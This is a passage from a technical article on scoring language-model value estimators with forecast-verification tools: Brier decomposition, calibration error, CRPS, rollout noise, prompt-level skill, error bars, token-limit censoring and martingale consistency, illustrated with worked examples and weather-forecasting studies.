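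Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0235 − 0.0475 + 0.25 = 0.226, as before. Most of the reliability error comes from the group at 0.9. The smallest group contributes over half of the resolution because its pass rate is furthest from the base rate. This estimator is most informative about responses that are likely to fail.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores. Relabelling each forecast with the observed frequency of its group changes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15, and lowers the Brier score from 0.226 to 0.2025. This drop of 0.0235 is the reliability term. Resolution is the difference of 0.0475 between the relabelled score and the base rate's score of 0.25. Skill relative to the base rate is therefore resolution minus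 reliability, divided by uncertainty. Perfect relabelling would raise it from 0.096 to 0.0475/0.25 = 0.19. Wrong labels remove nearly half of this estimator's potential skill, but most of the uncertainty would remain even with the right ones.

The rain forecasts from Niamey show the same thing in real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2020) call the two terms miscalibration and discrimination, and calculate them by relabelling the forecasts with isotonic regression.

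| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| Base rate | 0.244 | 0 | 0 |

The ensemble from a leading forecasting centre did worse than the base rate, but its discrimination was higher than that of its corrected version, which had a much better Brier score. The correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the information, and the Brier scores alone would not have shown either change. The record covers only 86 days, so chance may explain part of these differences.

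The split between reliability and resolution also depends on how the analyst relabels the forecasts. Siegert tested 27 yearly forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the last one. Their Brier score was 0.139. With five bins, reliability was 0.022 and resolution was 0.125. With a smooth logistic curve instead, they were 0.010 and 0.113. The bins could fit those 27 summers more closely than the curve could, which made the original forecasts look less reliable and more informative. If the forecasts within a bin vary, Murphy's three terms also don't add up exactly to the Brier score, though the mismatch here was below 0.0001. Calculating the terms as differences between scores, as Siegert does, makes the sum exact.

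Forecasters use the decomposition to find out why accuracy falls at longer lead times. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, found that the resolution of British temperature forecasts generally fell as lead time increased from one day to five, while reliability showed no clear trend. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, found a similar pattern in American forecasts of growth and inflation, which were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one because they lost resolution. Relabelling those forecasts would not have helped, because they showed no sign of miscalibration.

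### What a group's pass rate hides

Resolution measures only the differences between groups. The 50 prefixes with an estimate of 0.9 might all have a value of 0.70, or 35 of them might be certain to pass and 15 certain to fail. The table and every term of Murphy's decomposition would be the same in both cases.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the two cases with a further term. Write $S$ for the estimate, $C$ for the pass rate among all prefixes with that estimate, and $V$ for the value of the individual prefix. In this notation, their result for the Brier score is

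$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C-V)^2] + \mathbb{E}[V(1-V)],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome. The first term is reliability again. The second is the information that the estimator lost when it gave different prefixes the same number. The third is chance in the base model's sampling, which no estimator can remove.

If all 50 prefixes in the top group have a value of 0.70, the middle term for that group is 0. If 35 are certain to pass and 15 are certain to fail, the term is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a better estimator could have predicted every outcome. Relabelling can't reduce this term because it gives all 50 prefixes the same new number. Reducing it requires an estimator that distinguishes between prefixes within the group.

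When each case has only one outcome, an analyst has to guess the middle term from a model of the true probabilities. Sampling several rollouts from each of the 50 prefixes would measure it directly, by showing whether the prefixes' pass rates cluster around 0.70 or split into some near 0 and others near 1.

### Sharpness and resolution

*Sharpness* depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Forecasts of a pass-or-fail reward are sharp if they lie close to 0 or 1. One way to measure this is the average of $P(1-P)$, which is 0 if every forecast is 0 or 1 and 0.25 if every forecast is 0.5. For the 100 prefixes it is 0.152. This average is also the expected Brier score if every estimate were correct. The actual score is 0.226, so the estimates are sharper than their accuracy justifies.

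Anyone can make forecasts sharper by moving them towards 0 or 1. Suppose a developer changes 0.9 to 1 and 0.2 to 0, and leaves 0.5 alone. The average of $P(1-P)$ falls to 0.075, so the forecasts are twice as sharp by this measure. The groups contain the same prefixes, so the resolution is still 0.0475. But the reliability term rises to 0.0525 and the Brier score to 0.255, which is worse than always forecasting the base rate.

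"Sharpness" has more than one meaning in the literature. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, uses it for a term that Frederick Sanders introduced in 1963, the average variance of the outcomes within each group. This equals uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.2025 here. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that "sharpness term" is another name for resolution, which is 0.0475 here. Low values are good under the first definition but bad under the second, so a published sharpness figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

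Sharpness is still useful when forecasts are reliable. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. When forecasts of pass-or-fail outcomes are reliable, $P_k$ equals $f_k$ in every group, so the average of $P(1-P)$ equals the Brier score. Among reliable estimators, the sharper one by this measure therefore always has the better Brier score. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, likewise state that sharpness is related to resolution only if the forecast is calibrated, and is otherwise merely an attribute of the forecast.

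The restriction is serious because few real forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Pohle argues that the goal should be calibration and resolution together. Both are defined for every forecast, and Murphy's decomposition shows how much each contributes to the score. Sharpness subject to calibration then becomes a special case. Pohle's version suits value estimates better because it can evaluate the estimator in the example, whose score is improved by 0.0475 through resolution and worsened by 0.0235 through the reliability term. The older principle does not apply to that estimator.

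The two goals can conflict. Suppose a second estimator can't distinguish the top two groups. It gives all 80 of their prefixes a forecast of 0.5875, which is their joint pass rate, and gives the other 20 a forecast of 0.15. It is perfectly reliable, but its resolution is only 0.031. Its Brier score of 0.219 is better than the first estimator's 0.226, even though the first distinguishes the groups better and would score 0.2025 after relabelling. Bröcker concludes that, in general, a score alone doesn't show which of two unreliable forecasts has more information, because one forecast's poor reliability may outweigh the other's poor resolution. Resolution is therefore the better comparison for a developer who can relabel the forecasts, and the Brier score is better for one who has to use the raw numbers.

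### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often report a different number. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|P_k - f_k|.$$

It resembles Murphy's reliability term but uses absolute differences instead of squares. For the 100 prefixes it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.14, which means the estimates are 14 percentage points away from their groups' pass rates on average.

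Expected calibration error is limited because its formula doesn't include resolution. An estimator that outputs 0.5 for all 100 prefixes has a single group with a pass rate of 0.5, so its expected calibration error is 0, the best possible. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a starker example, in which half the cases have a success probability of 0.9, half have 0.1, and the forecaster always says 0.5. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who knew the two probabilities would score 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is due to lost information, which calibration error doesn't measure.

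Researchers who choose estimators by this measure can therefore end up with a useless one. The constant forecast would rank above the original estimates, even though it has the worse Brier score. The constant and the relabelled estimates would get the same score, even though their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.2025. Researchers also normally calculate the measure from bins, so errors in opposite directions within one bin can cancel, as they did for the estimates of 0.82 and 0.98.

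Reporting resolution alongside calibration error keeps a constant forecast of the base rate from looking like a good one. To compare many forecasters at once, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) plot discrimination against miscalibration, with one point for each forecaster and diagonal lines connecting points with equal Brier scores. A constant forecast of the base rate falls at the origin because it has no miscalibration and no discrimination.

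### Graded rewards

For a graded reward, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 10, the right test depends on what the estimator outputs. If it outputs a single estimate of the average reward, squared error still works. Murphy's decomposition also still applies, with each group's mean reward replacing its pass rate and the variance of the rewards as the uncertainty term.

If the estimator outputs a whole distribution of possible rewards, the usual score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It turns the graded outcome into many yes-or-no questions. For every threshold $t$, the forecast gives a probability $F(t)$ that the reward will be at most $t$, and the outcome settles whether it was. The CRPS adds up the squared errors over all thresholds:

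$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le t\}\big)^2\,dt.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{y \le t\}$ is 1 if the reward $y$ is at most $t$ and 0 otherwise. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS is the squared error of a single pass-or-fail forecast, and its average over many forecasts is the Brier score.

An equivalent formula is more convenient when the forecast is a set of samples:

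$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose the forecast consists of the rewards 2, 4 and 6, each equally likely, and the response earns 4. The average distance to the outcome is (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.33. The nine ordered pairs of forecasts, including each value paired with itself, have an average distance of 16/9 = 1.78, and half of that is 0.89. The score is 1.33 − 0.89 = 0.44.

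The integral gives the same result. Between thresholds of 2 and 4, the forecast probability is 1/3 and the correct answer is 0. Between 4 and 6, the forecast probability is 2/3 and the correct answer is 1. Each interval has length 2 and a squared error of 1/9, so the integral is 2 × 1/9 + 2 × 1/9 = 4/9.

A forecast of exactly 4 would have scored 0, so spreading the forecast adds a penalty of 0.44 when the centre is right. If the response had earned 6, the spread-out forecast would have scored 1.11 and the exact one 2. A forecaster therefore gains from spreading the forecast only as widely as the rewards vary.

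The CRPS can detect errors that do not show up in an average. If half of a prefix's endings earn 1 and half earn 0, a forecast that every ending will earn 0.5 has the correct mean, so squared error on the mean does not detect the mistake. The forecast's CRPS is 0.5 whichever ending occurs, while the correct distribution has a lower CRPS of 0.25. However, the CRPS is a poor test for an estimator that outputs only a mean. As Gneiting and colleagues point out, it reduces to absolute error for a single-number forecast, and expected absolute error is lowest at the median.

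Meteorologists check the calibration of a whole distribution with a histogram of the *probability integral transform*. The transform is $F(y)$, the forecast probability of a reward no higher than the actual reward $y$. If the forecast put 80% of its probability at or below the actual reward, the transform is 0.8. When the reward is continuous and the forecasts are correct, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the histogram over many cases should be flat. A U shape usually means the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in their tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

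The *rank histogram* checks reliability when the forecast is a set of samples. The analyst ranks the actual outcome among the sampled forecasts by size and records its position. For example, if the sampled forecasts are rewards of 2, 4 and 6, an actual reward of 5 comes third out of four. If the forecasts are reliable, each of the four positions should be equally common over many cases. Uncorrected weather ensembles often fail this test because their members tend to be too alike.

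Rollouts should pass this test automatically. If nine rollouts and one further response come from the same prefix, model and settings, the further response is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, apart from ties. A clearly uneven histogram would suggest that the rollouts and the responses came from different settings, so the test is useful to run before using the rollouts to judge an estimator.

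A flat histogram doesn't prove that a forecast is good. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who knew the true distribution, with three flawed ones. One always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is the equivalent, for graded outcomes, of always forecasting the base rate. Another, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chose at random among forecasts that were too high, too low or too wide. All four histograms were essentially flat. Hamill's forecaster produced a flat one because its errors cancelled almost exactly over many cases. The average CRPS did differ, at 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's and 0.78 for the long-run distribution.

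## How can the estimates be tested at each lead time?

Suppose an estimator forecasts a 0.7 chance of passing for 100 prefixes near the start of their responses and 100 near the end. Half of the early ones and 90% of the late ones pass. The pass rate over all 200 is 70%, so a reliability diagram that pools them would show one point on the diagonal, even though the estimates are 0.2 too high at the long lead time and 0.2 too low at the short one.

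The overall Brier score is 0.21. Replacing 0.7 with 0.5 for the early prefixes and 0.9 for the late ones would lower it to 0.17. A correction that ignores lead time would change nothing, because 0.7 is already the correct estimate for the pooled set.

A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, warns that pooling samples can mask variations, so meteorologists usually score each lead time separately. When Sop Nkuiate and colleagues did this for British temperatures, a physics-based ensemble scored better than an AI-based one from one to four days ahead but worse on day five, a reversal that a single average would have hidden.

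### A test procedure

A similar test for value estimates has eight steps.

1. Fix the base model, the sampling settings, the token limit and the program that grades the responses. Together these define the value.
2. Sample prompts that played no part in training the estimator.
3. Let the base model write several responses to each prompt without guidance.
4. Cut every response at token counts chosen in advance, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000.
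5. Run the estimator on each prefix and record its output.
6. Observe an outcome for each prefix, either from the rest of the original response or from fresh rollouts.
7. Calculate the Brier score, reliability, resolution and skill separately for each cut.
8. Repeat the calculation on resampled sets of prompts to get error bars.

Wang and colleagues published the closest procedure for language models. They sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts, cut every response in nine places and ran 128 rollouts from each cut. That made 4,608 prefixes and about 590,000 rollouts for each of the ten model checkpoints they examined. They took the prompts from the training set, so the results may not hold for unfamiliar problems.

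Park and colleagues also sampled eight responses per question, but they cut after every reasoning step and ran eight rollouts from each cut. A solution of twenty steps therefore supplies four times as many prefixes as a solution of five, so long solutions dominate any pooled average. Computing a separate score for each cut position avoids this, because each response counts at most once in each score.

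### One outcome or many rollouts

The estimate at each prefix can be tested against the outcome of the original response, which requires no further generation. Sampling new completions from each prefix takes a lot of compute but measures the prefix's value more precisely. The same estimator gets different scores under the two methods.

Let $f$ be the estimate for a prefix, $p$ its true value, and $K$ the number of passes in $N$ independent rollouts. The squared error against the observed pass rate is

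$$\left(f-\tfrac{K}{N}\right)^2 = (f-p)^2 + 2(f-p)\left(p-\tfrac{K}{N}\right) + \left(p-\tfrac{K}{N}\right)^2.$$

For a given prefix, $K/N$ equals $p$ on average, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages to the variance of $K/N$, which is $p(1-p)/N$. Averaging over prefixes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f-\tfrac{K}{N}\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-p)^2\right] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}.$$

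The first term on the right is the estimator's error, and the second is noise from the rollouts. With $N=1$, the left side is the ordinary expected Brier score. The table shows the result for an estimate of 0.6 when the true value is 0.5.

| Rollouts per prefix | Estimator's error | Noise | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

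With eight rollouts, the noise is still three times the estimator's error. Park and colleagues calculate their Brier scores from eight-rollout pass rates, so their figures look much better than Brier scores from single outcomes would. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, scored each of their ten responses per question separately, and they note that averaging the outcomes first would have changed the criterion.

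With at least two rollouts per prefix, a researcher can remove the noise by subtracting

$$\frac{\frac{K}{N}\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)}{N-1}$$

from each squared error. This quantity equals $p(1-p)/N$ on average, so what remains is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}[(f-p)^2]$. A perfect estimator would score zero apart from sampling error. Single outcomes don't allow the correction, because $N-1$ is then zero.

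However, single outcomes are better for measuring reliability. Suppose a researcher can generate only 800 completions to find the pass rate of prefixes with an estimate of 0.5, and that the true values of these prefixes vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. One completion from each of 800 prefixes, all from different prompts, gives a standard error of 0.018. Eight completions from each of 100 prefixes give 0.033, because the smaller set of prefixes is less representative. Repeated rollouts are useful when the researcher wants to know how much the true values of prefixes with the same estimate differ.

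Rollout noise can also make prefixes with the same value look different. If every prefix has a value of 0.5 and is tested with eight rollouts, about 29% of them will have a pass rate of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. A researcher who picked out the prefixes with low pass rates would conclude that a perfect forecast of 0.5 was far too high for them. Grouping prefixes by their estimates, as a reliability diagram does, avoids this error.

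In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model to output a probability distribution over the prefix's value, rather than treating $K/N$ as the true value. They train it to give high probability to the observed count, such as 11 passes in 16 rollouts. The negative logarithm of that probability is a proper score, so it could also be used to test the estimates. Unlike squared error on the mean, it would also penalise a model that expressed too much or too little certainty about the value.

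### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Meteorologists have a comparable problem because thermometer and rain gauge readings contain errors. Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, note that researchers usually validate ensemble forecasts as if the observations were exact. According to CAWCR's guide, this is acceptable when the observation errors are much smaller than the expected forecast errors. With eight rollouts, the observed pass rate has a standard error of 0.18 when the value is 0.5, which is too large to meet this condition for a good estimator.

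Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, finds that when observations contain errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations instead of the truth, and the scores vary with the quality of the observations. Rollout noise has only the second effect on squared error. The noise term in the formula doesn't contain $f$, so the estimate that equals $p$ still has the best expected score.

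A faulty grading program can distort both the score an estimate receives and the rollouts used to check it. Suppose the program rejects 10% of correct answers because it doesn't recognise their format, and never accepts a wrong one. A prefix that leads to a correct answer 80% of the time will then pass only 72% of the time. An estimate of 0.72 will get a better score than 0.80, and extra rollouts will converge on 0.72. That is the right forecast if the reward is simply the program's grade, but it is too low for a user who wants to know whether the answer will be correct.

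A talk at a workshop held by ECMWF (2007) compared adding the observation error to the forecasts with removing it from the observations. In the grading example, the first remedy multiplies a forecast of correctness by 0.9 before comparing it with the pass rate, and the second divides the pass rate by 0.9. Both require checking the program's error rate separately, for instance by having people regrade a sample of answers.

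### Skill that comes from the prompts

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two small islands where the weather is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast is each island's usual range of temperatures. They simulated 40,000 days on each island, with random forecasts drawn from that island's climate, and scored the forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. The forecasts contained no information about any particular day, so their skill should have been zero. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the two islands' forecasts, the Brier skill score was positive, and it rose as they made one island warmer and the other colder.

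The error came from the reference forecast, which used the islands' pooled base rate of 0.5. That rate was wrong for both islands once their climates differed, so any forecast that distinguished the warm island from the cold one easily beat it.

Differences in prompt difficulty can also give a high skill score to an estimator that ignores the response. Suppose the base model solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. An estimator that uses only the prompt assigns 0.9 to every prefix of a response to an easy prompt and 0.1 to every prefix of a response to a hard one. Its Brier score is 0.09. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the estimator's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

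This estimator is useless for guided decoding because it gives every continuation of a prompt the same score. Ranking measures may not reveal this. In the pooled data, a randomly chosen passing prefix scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within any one prompt, the figure is 50%, no better than chance.

Hamill and Juras suggest giving each group its own base rate. For prompts, the skill becomes

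$$\text{skill within prompts} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i n_i B_i}{\sum_i n_i B_{\text{ref},i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of prefixes from prompt $i$, $B_i$ is the estimator's Brier score on them, and $B_{\text{ref},i}$ is the score of that prompt's own base rate. For the estimator that looks only at the prompt, both sums are the same and the skill is zero.

Hamill and Juras also propose calculating a skill score for each group and averaging the results. This works poorly when each group is a prompt, because a prompt that the base model always solves has a reference score of zero, and the calculation would divide by it. The formula above avoids this problem but gives more weight to prompts with uncertain outcomes. Each prefix adds 0.25 to the lower sum for a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, but only 0.0475 for one with a pass rate of 95%. Hamill and Juras consider this kind of uneven weighting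 undesirable. It seems reasonable for testing a decoder's estimator, since the choice between continuations hardly matters when nearly all of them pass.

The effect can be large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, a measure of yes-or-no forecasts on which random guesses get zero. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.415. The weighted average was about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often more than 5 mm of rain fell in 24 hours and scored each group separately.

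The base rate for each prompt should come from separate responses. A base rate calculated from the same eight outcomes used for the test fits them too well, so an estimator that gave each prompt's exact pass rate would seem to have a skill of about −0.14 instead of zero. With a hundred separate responses per prompt, the bias shrinks to about 0.01. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring the base-rate forecast itself before any other analysis, to confirm that its skill is zero.

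A more direct test for guided decoding is to compare pairs of prefixes from the same prompt at the same cut and count how often the estimator scores the better one higher. Ranking prefixes with similar values reliably takes many rollouts. If two prefixes have values of 0.6 and 0.5, eight rollouts from each will rank them in the wrong order 25% of the time and tie them another 18%, so even a perfect estimator would seem to make many mistakes.

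Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with neighbouring cuts of a single response. In one analysis, they counted only changes in the pass rate larger than their estimated standard error. This left 1,339 of 4,096 changes for the last checkpoint of the standard training method. Filtering makes the test less noisy, but the result applies only to the larger changes.

### Error bars

Prefixes from the same response share most of their text and often their outcome, and responses to the same prompt share its difficulty, so an error bar that treats every prefix as independent will be far too narrow.

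Treating prefixes from the same prompt as independent can make the standard error much too small. Wang and colleagues used 64 prompts, with eight responses to each and nine cuts per response, which gives 4,608 prefixes. In a test of that size, if half of all possible prompts had a pass rate of 90% and half had 10%, treating the prefixes as independent would give a standard error of 0.007 for the overall pass rate. The true standard error, over repeated draws of 64 prompts, would be 0.052. Scoring each cut separately leaves one prefix per response, but responses to the same prompt are still correlated, and treating the 512 responses as independent would give a standard error of only 0.022.

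Resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap, gives error bars for the scores. The software draws 64 prompts at random from the original 64, allowing repeats, and keeps every response, cut and rollout that belongs to each. It then recalculates the scores and repeats the process a few thousand times. The error bar spans the middle 95% of the results. To compare two estimators, the software should score both on the same draws and record the difference, because a draw with many hard prompts affects both estimators' scores.

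Jiang and colleagues resample whole questions this way 4,000 times, within groups of the same subject and difficulty. Wang and colleagues resample the 512 responses and keep the prompts fixed. They say their intervals are conditional on those prompts, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with 64 different problems.

Spreading the responses over more prompts also helps. In the example, 512 prompts with one response each would reduce the true standard error from 0.052 to 0.022. But a researcher needs at least two responses per prompt to measure skill within prompts, so the best design depends on which result matters more.

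### Lead time when the length is unknown

Jiang and colleagues give an example of how much response lengths can vary. They asked one model several times for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response found the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer after 3,032. A third was still checking small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit. After 1,000 tokens, the first response was 68% complete and the second was 33%. The third had at least 3,096 tokens to go, but its percentage is unknown because it was cut off before it finished.

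Wang and colleagues cut their responses at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the final length. This puts short and long responses on a common scale, but the position of each cut depends on where the response ended. Suppose a 500-token prefix is equally likely to lead to a total length of 1,000 tokens, with a 90% pass rate, or 3,000 tokens, with a 30% pass rate. Its value is 0.6. But it is a halfway cut only if the response ended at 1,000 tokens, so the original responses cut there pass 90% of the time, and a correct forecast of 0.6 would look much too low.

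Choosing the cut by counting back from the end, such as 200 tokens before the response finishes, causes the same error. Wang and colleagues used fresh rollouts, which avoid this error because they can end at any length. The original outcomes are a fair test only if the rule for choosing the cut uses no information from after the cut.

Fixed token counts satisfy that requirement, but they change which responses remain in the test. A test at 2,000 tokens includes only responses longer than that, and long responses are not typical. In all ten model configurations that Jiang and colleagues studied, the rate at which unfinished responses ended correctly rose early and then declined. In several configurations, the rate of incorrect endings eventually overtook it. The base rate can therefore differ greatly between cuts, so each cut needs its own reference forecast.

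An estimator may have less skill at 2,000 tokens than at 250 because it forecasts worse there, or because the responses to easy prompts have already ended. To tell which, a researcher can take the responses that ran past 2,000 tokens and test those same responses at every earlier cut. This selects responses by their final length, so it again requires fresh rollouts.

Neither measure directly gives the lead time at the moment of the forecast. A researcher could instead define lead time as the median number of tokens that the base model would still write from the prefix. Rollouts can measure both this median and the pass rate, preferably with half used for each, because long rollouts may fail more often. Jiang and colleagues also cite a method that uses less compute, which predicts the remaining tokens from the model's internal activity. The researcher could then sort prefixes into bands of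 expected lead time without using where any particular response ends.

### Responses that reach the token limit

Jiang and colleagues collected 278,700 responses to MATH problems, 3.42% of which reached the 4,096-token limit. The proportion varied widely between models, so how unfinished responses are treated affects some results much more than others. The table gives the pass rates of two models on the 1,387 questions reserved for evaluation.

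| Model | Unfinished responses, of 13,870 | Pass rate if they count as failures | Pass rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1,350 | 88.2% | 97.7% |

Leaving out unfinished responses biases the test, because the estimator makes its forecast before anyone knows which responses will finish. Counting them as failures clearly defines the value as the probability of a correct answer within the token limit. Rollouts must then stop at the original limit. If that limit is 4,096 tokens, a rollout from a 2,000-token prefix should stop after another 2,096, because allowing another 4,096 would measure a different value.

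Counting them as failures does combine two different events, since a wrong answer and an unfinished one both earn zero. Jiang and colleagues keep them apart with competing-risks analysis, a method from medical statistics for cases in which one event rules out another. At each token count, their model estimates how quickly unfinished responses are ending correctly and how quickly they are ending incorrectly. From these two rates it calculates three probabilities for any number of tokens $t$:

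$$F_{\text{correct}}(t) + F_{\text{incorrect}}(t) + S(t) = 1,$$

where $S(t)$ is the probability that the response is still unfinished. A response that reaches the limit enters the analysis as *censored*, which means that it had not finished by then and that its eventual result is unknown.

The test averages two Brier scores, one for correct completion and one for incorrect completion, and then averages the result over every token count up to the limit. On the evaluation questions, the model scored 0.0910. A version without information about the question scored 0.0973, so knowing the question reduced the error by 6.4%.

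These forecasts use only the prompt, and Jiang and colleagues leave updating them during generation to future work. A researcher could apply the same scores to unfinished responses by counting from the point where each response is cut off. That would show whether an estimator's errors concern the reasoning or the remaining length. Errors about remaining length matter more for Qwen3.5 9B, because 83% of its unsuccessful responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

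## How should successive estimates for one response fit together?

Scoring each lead time separately compares each estimate with the final reward, but not with the estimates before and after it. Comparing the estimates with each other can reveal errors even without rewards. For example, if an estimator gives a prompt 0.4, but its estimates after the first sentence average 0.5 over the sentences the base model might write, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

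True values always fit together. In the pen problem, the base model gets the multiplication right 90% of the time, which leads to a value of 0.80, and wrong 10% of the time, which leads to 0. The average is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, the value of the prompt. In general, if $V_t$ is the value after $t$ steps,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid \text{prefix}_t] = V_t.$$

The true value can rise or fall at any step, but its average change from any prefix is zero. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. An estimator has *consistency* if its estimates also have zero average change from every prefix. The average must use the base model's probabilities, because when a guided decoder keeps the better of two continuations, values tend to rise along the response even if the estimator is perfect.

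### How much the estimates should move

Suppose a prompt has a value of 0.4, and the first half of the response is equally likely to raise the value to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. The table shows the true values through the end of the response.

| Values | Probability | Sum of squared revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, pass | 0.3 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.6, fail | 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
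| 0.4, 0.2, pass | 0.1 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| 0.4, 0.2, fail | 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |

Weighted by probability, the sums average 0.24, which is 0.4 × 0.6. Any other route from 0.4 to a pass or fail would give the same average. The martingale property makes $\mathbb{E}[V_t V_{t+1}]$ equal to $\mathbb{E}[V_t^2]$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2] = \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}^2] - \mathbb{E}[V_t^2].$$

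Summing this over all $T$ steps cancels everything except the first and last terms, leaving $\mathbb{E}[V_T^2] - V_0^2$. The last value, $V_T$, is the reward, which is either 0 or 1 and so equals its own square. $\mathbb{E}[V_T^2]$ is therefore the average reward, $V_0$, and the total is $V_0 - V_0^2 = V_0(1-V_0)$.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this result to test whether people change their minds rationally. They call the sum of squared revisions "movement" and $p(1-p)$ "uncertainty". They prove that, over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

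The next table applies the test to four estimators. All start at the correct 0.4 but give different estimates after the good and bad first halves.

| Estimates halfway | First squared revision | Final squared revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.2 (correct) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 or 0.1 (overreaction) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 or 0.3 (slow updating) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 in both cases (uninformative) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

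The final squared revision is the expected Brier score at the halfway point. Overreaction and slow updating have equally bad scores, but overreaction produces too much total movement and slow updating too little. The uninformative estimator has the right total because all its movement comes when the outcome replaces the estimate. To detect this estimator, an analyst has to check how much the estimates move before the outcome, because that movement is zero instead of 0.04.

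Random noise also adds movement. If each estimate has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, Augenblick and Rabin show that movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by $2\sigma^2$ per step. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 200 steps would add about 1.0 to an expected total of 0.24. Reading the same estimator at ten points would add only 0.05, and the expected total without noise would still be 0.24. In a neural network, errors at neighbouring tokens are probably similar, which would make the effect smaller.

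A single response can sometimes be evidence that the estimates move too much, but never that they move too little. Augenblick and Rabin's bound implies that correct estimates starting at 0.4 have a total movement above 2.64 at most 5% of the time. There is no similar lower limit. Suppose a response has 100 steps, each with a 0.9% chance of a fatal error. The value rises slightly after every safe step, so a response that passes has a total movement of about 0.004. Responses that fail raise the average to the expected level because their values drop to 0 in one jump.

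The practical test therefore pools many responses and divides the average excess movement by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that the normal approximation is adequate once the total movement in the data reaches 3. At 0.24 per response, that takes about 13 responses, although detecting a small excess would take many more. The excess for a revision from $p$ to $p'$ is $(2p-1)(p-p')$, which is zero when $p = 0.5$, so the test can't detect faulty revisions that start from 0.5.

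Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% too much. A baseball-prediction algorithm's forecasts moved slightly too little. Total movement can also be correct because two opposite errors cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most reasoning steps hardly change a response's value and a few change it greatly, so value estimates could have both errors too. A researcher could check for this by testing prefixes where the next step matters little separately from those where it matters a lot.

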